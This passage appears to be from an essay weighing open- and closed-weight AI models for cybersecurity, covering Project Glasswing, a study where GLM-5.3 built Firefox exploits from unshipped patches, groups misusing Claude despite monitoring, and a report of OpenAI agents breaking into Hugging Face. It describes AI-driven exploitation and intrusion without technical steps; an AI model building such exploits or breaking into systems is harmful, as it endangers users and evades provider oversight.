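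Temporary control can still be useful if defenders use the time well. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say those organisations found over 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. The head start lasted about four months, until Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August.

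A security fix protects people only once it reaches their computers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model GLM-5.3 a set of fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet shipped to users. The model worked out what the fixes repaired and built attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on a person's computer and steal saved passwords. A programme like Glasswing that produces thousands of fixes can therefore also help attackers, unless software makers deliver the fixes quickly.

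In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that strict limits on hosted models mainly hurt defenders. Saxe writes that attackers are unlikely to rely on a service that watches and blocks them when open-weight models are only a few months behind. Saxe would make strong hacking abilities widely available on hosted models, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. The threat reports contradict part of Saxe's argument, because state-sponsored and criminal groups have used Claude despite the monitoring. They may have wanted the better model, or not expected to be caught. As open-weight models improve, such groups have less reason to take the risk, and those that switch won't appear in any provider's reports.

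Defenders use open-weight models too. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI agents that had broken in. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. It also quotes Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. The Firefox experiment supports Papadatos's point about speed, but it doesn't show that defenders would be better off without open-weight models of their own.

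The Next Web also reports that the White House's voluntary framework for checking models' hacking abilities covers some closed models but apparently no open ones. If the aim is to limit misuse, open models need the checks more, because a mistake with a hosted model is much easier to correct.

### Safety and sales

Companies on both sides make money from the position they defend. Keeping weights secret protects Anthropic's sales whether or not it prevents attacks. Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 was about a competing model that costs $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output, compared with $4 and $20 for Claude Opus 5.5.

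Open-weight developers also profit from control. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the weights, and its licence for Kimi K3 gives it a say over some of the businesses that resell the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks because of the risk of hacking. The delay gave defenders little time to prepare, and while it lasted, customers who wanted the model had to buy it from Z.ai.

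Decisions that cost a company money are better evidence that it cares about safety. Anthropic gave up sales when it limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and Moonshot knowingly released a model that was worse at one skill than it could have been. Measures against distillation are much weaker evidence, because Anthropic would want to hide Claude's reasoning from its competitors even if nobody could use a copy to do harm.
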